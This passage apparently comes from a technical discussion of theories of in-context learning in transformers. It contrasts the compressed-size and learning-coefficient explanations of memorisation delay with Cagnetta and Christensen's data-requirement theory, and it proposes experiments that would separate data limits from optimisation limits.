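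The two theories disagree about complexity. The compressed size of dMMSE keeps growing with the pool, whereas the measured learning coefficient levelled off at 32 vectors. Delays grew longer between 32 and 128 vectors, which favours compressed size unless the coefficient estimates are wrong. A better test would use pools of equal size but different structure. For example, a pool would compress well if every stored vector were a simple combination of a few others. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula would then predict earlier memorisation, after allowing for any change in ΔL. The other theory would predict it only if the network's learning coefficient also fell.

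Cagnetta and Christensen offer an alternative to both accounts. They call Wurgaft and colleagues' framework phenomenological, meaning that it describes the competition without deriving its timing from the data. Their topic problem is equivalent to the urn problem. In their theory, the amount of data needed to learn the general solution does not depend on the number of topics, while the amount needed for the specialised solution is proportional to that number. Both predictions matched the behaviour of one-layer transformers without any fitted parameters. Cagnetta and Christensen also object to the word "memorising", because the specialised predictor stores the topics and not the training documents.

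Cagnetta and Christensen measure how much data a model needs, by varying the number of distinct documents and tuning the training for each case. Wurgaft and colleagues supply new sequences at every step, so their experiments measure how long optimisation takes. Growth in proportion to the number of topics in the first study therefore doesn't contradict the faster growth in the second. By a rough calculation from the first theory, a few hundred sequences would make specialising worthwhile with 512 urns, yet the run with 512 urns lasted 10 million steps of 64 sequences. The delay must come from optimisation, so a theory based only on the amount of data cannot predict it.

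Training on a fixed set of sequences, with M well above the threshold, could test the same distinction in regression. If a lack of data keeps the model from switching to dMMSE, adding sequences should cause the switch at a predictable point. If optimisation is the obstacle, adding data should make little difference, but changing the learning rate or how quickly individual circuits develop should shift when the switch happens, as it did for urns and Markov chains.
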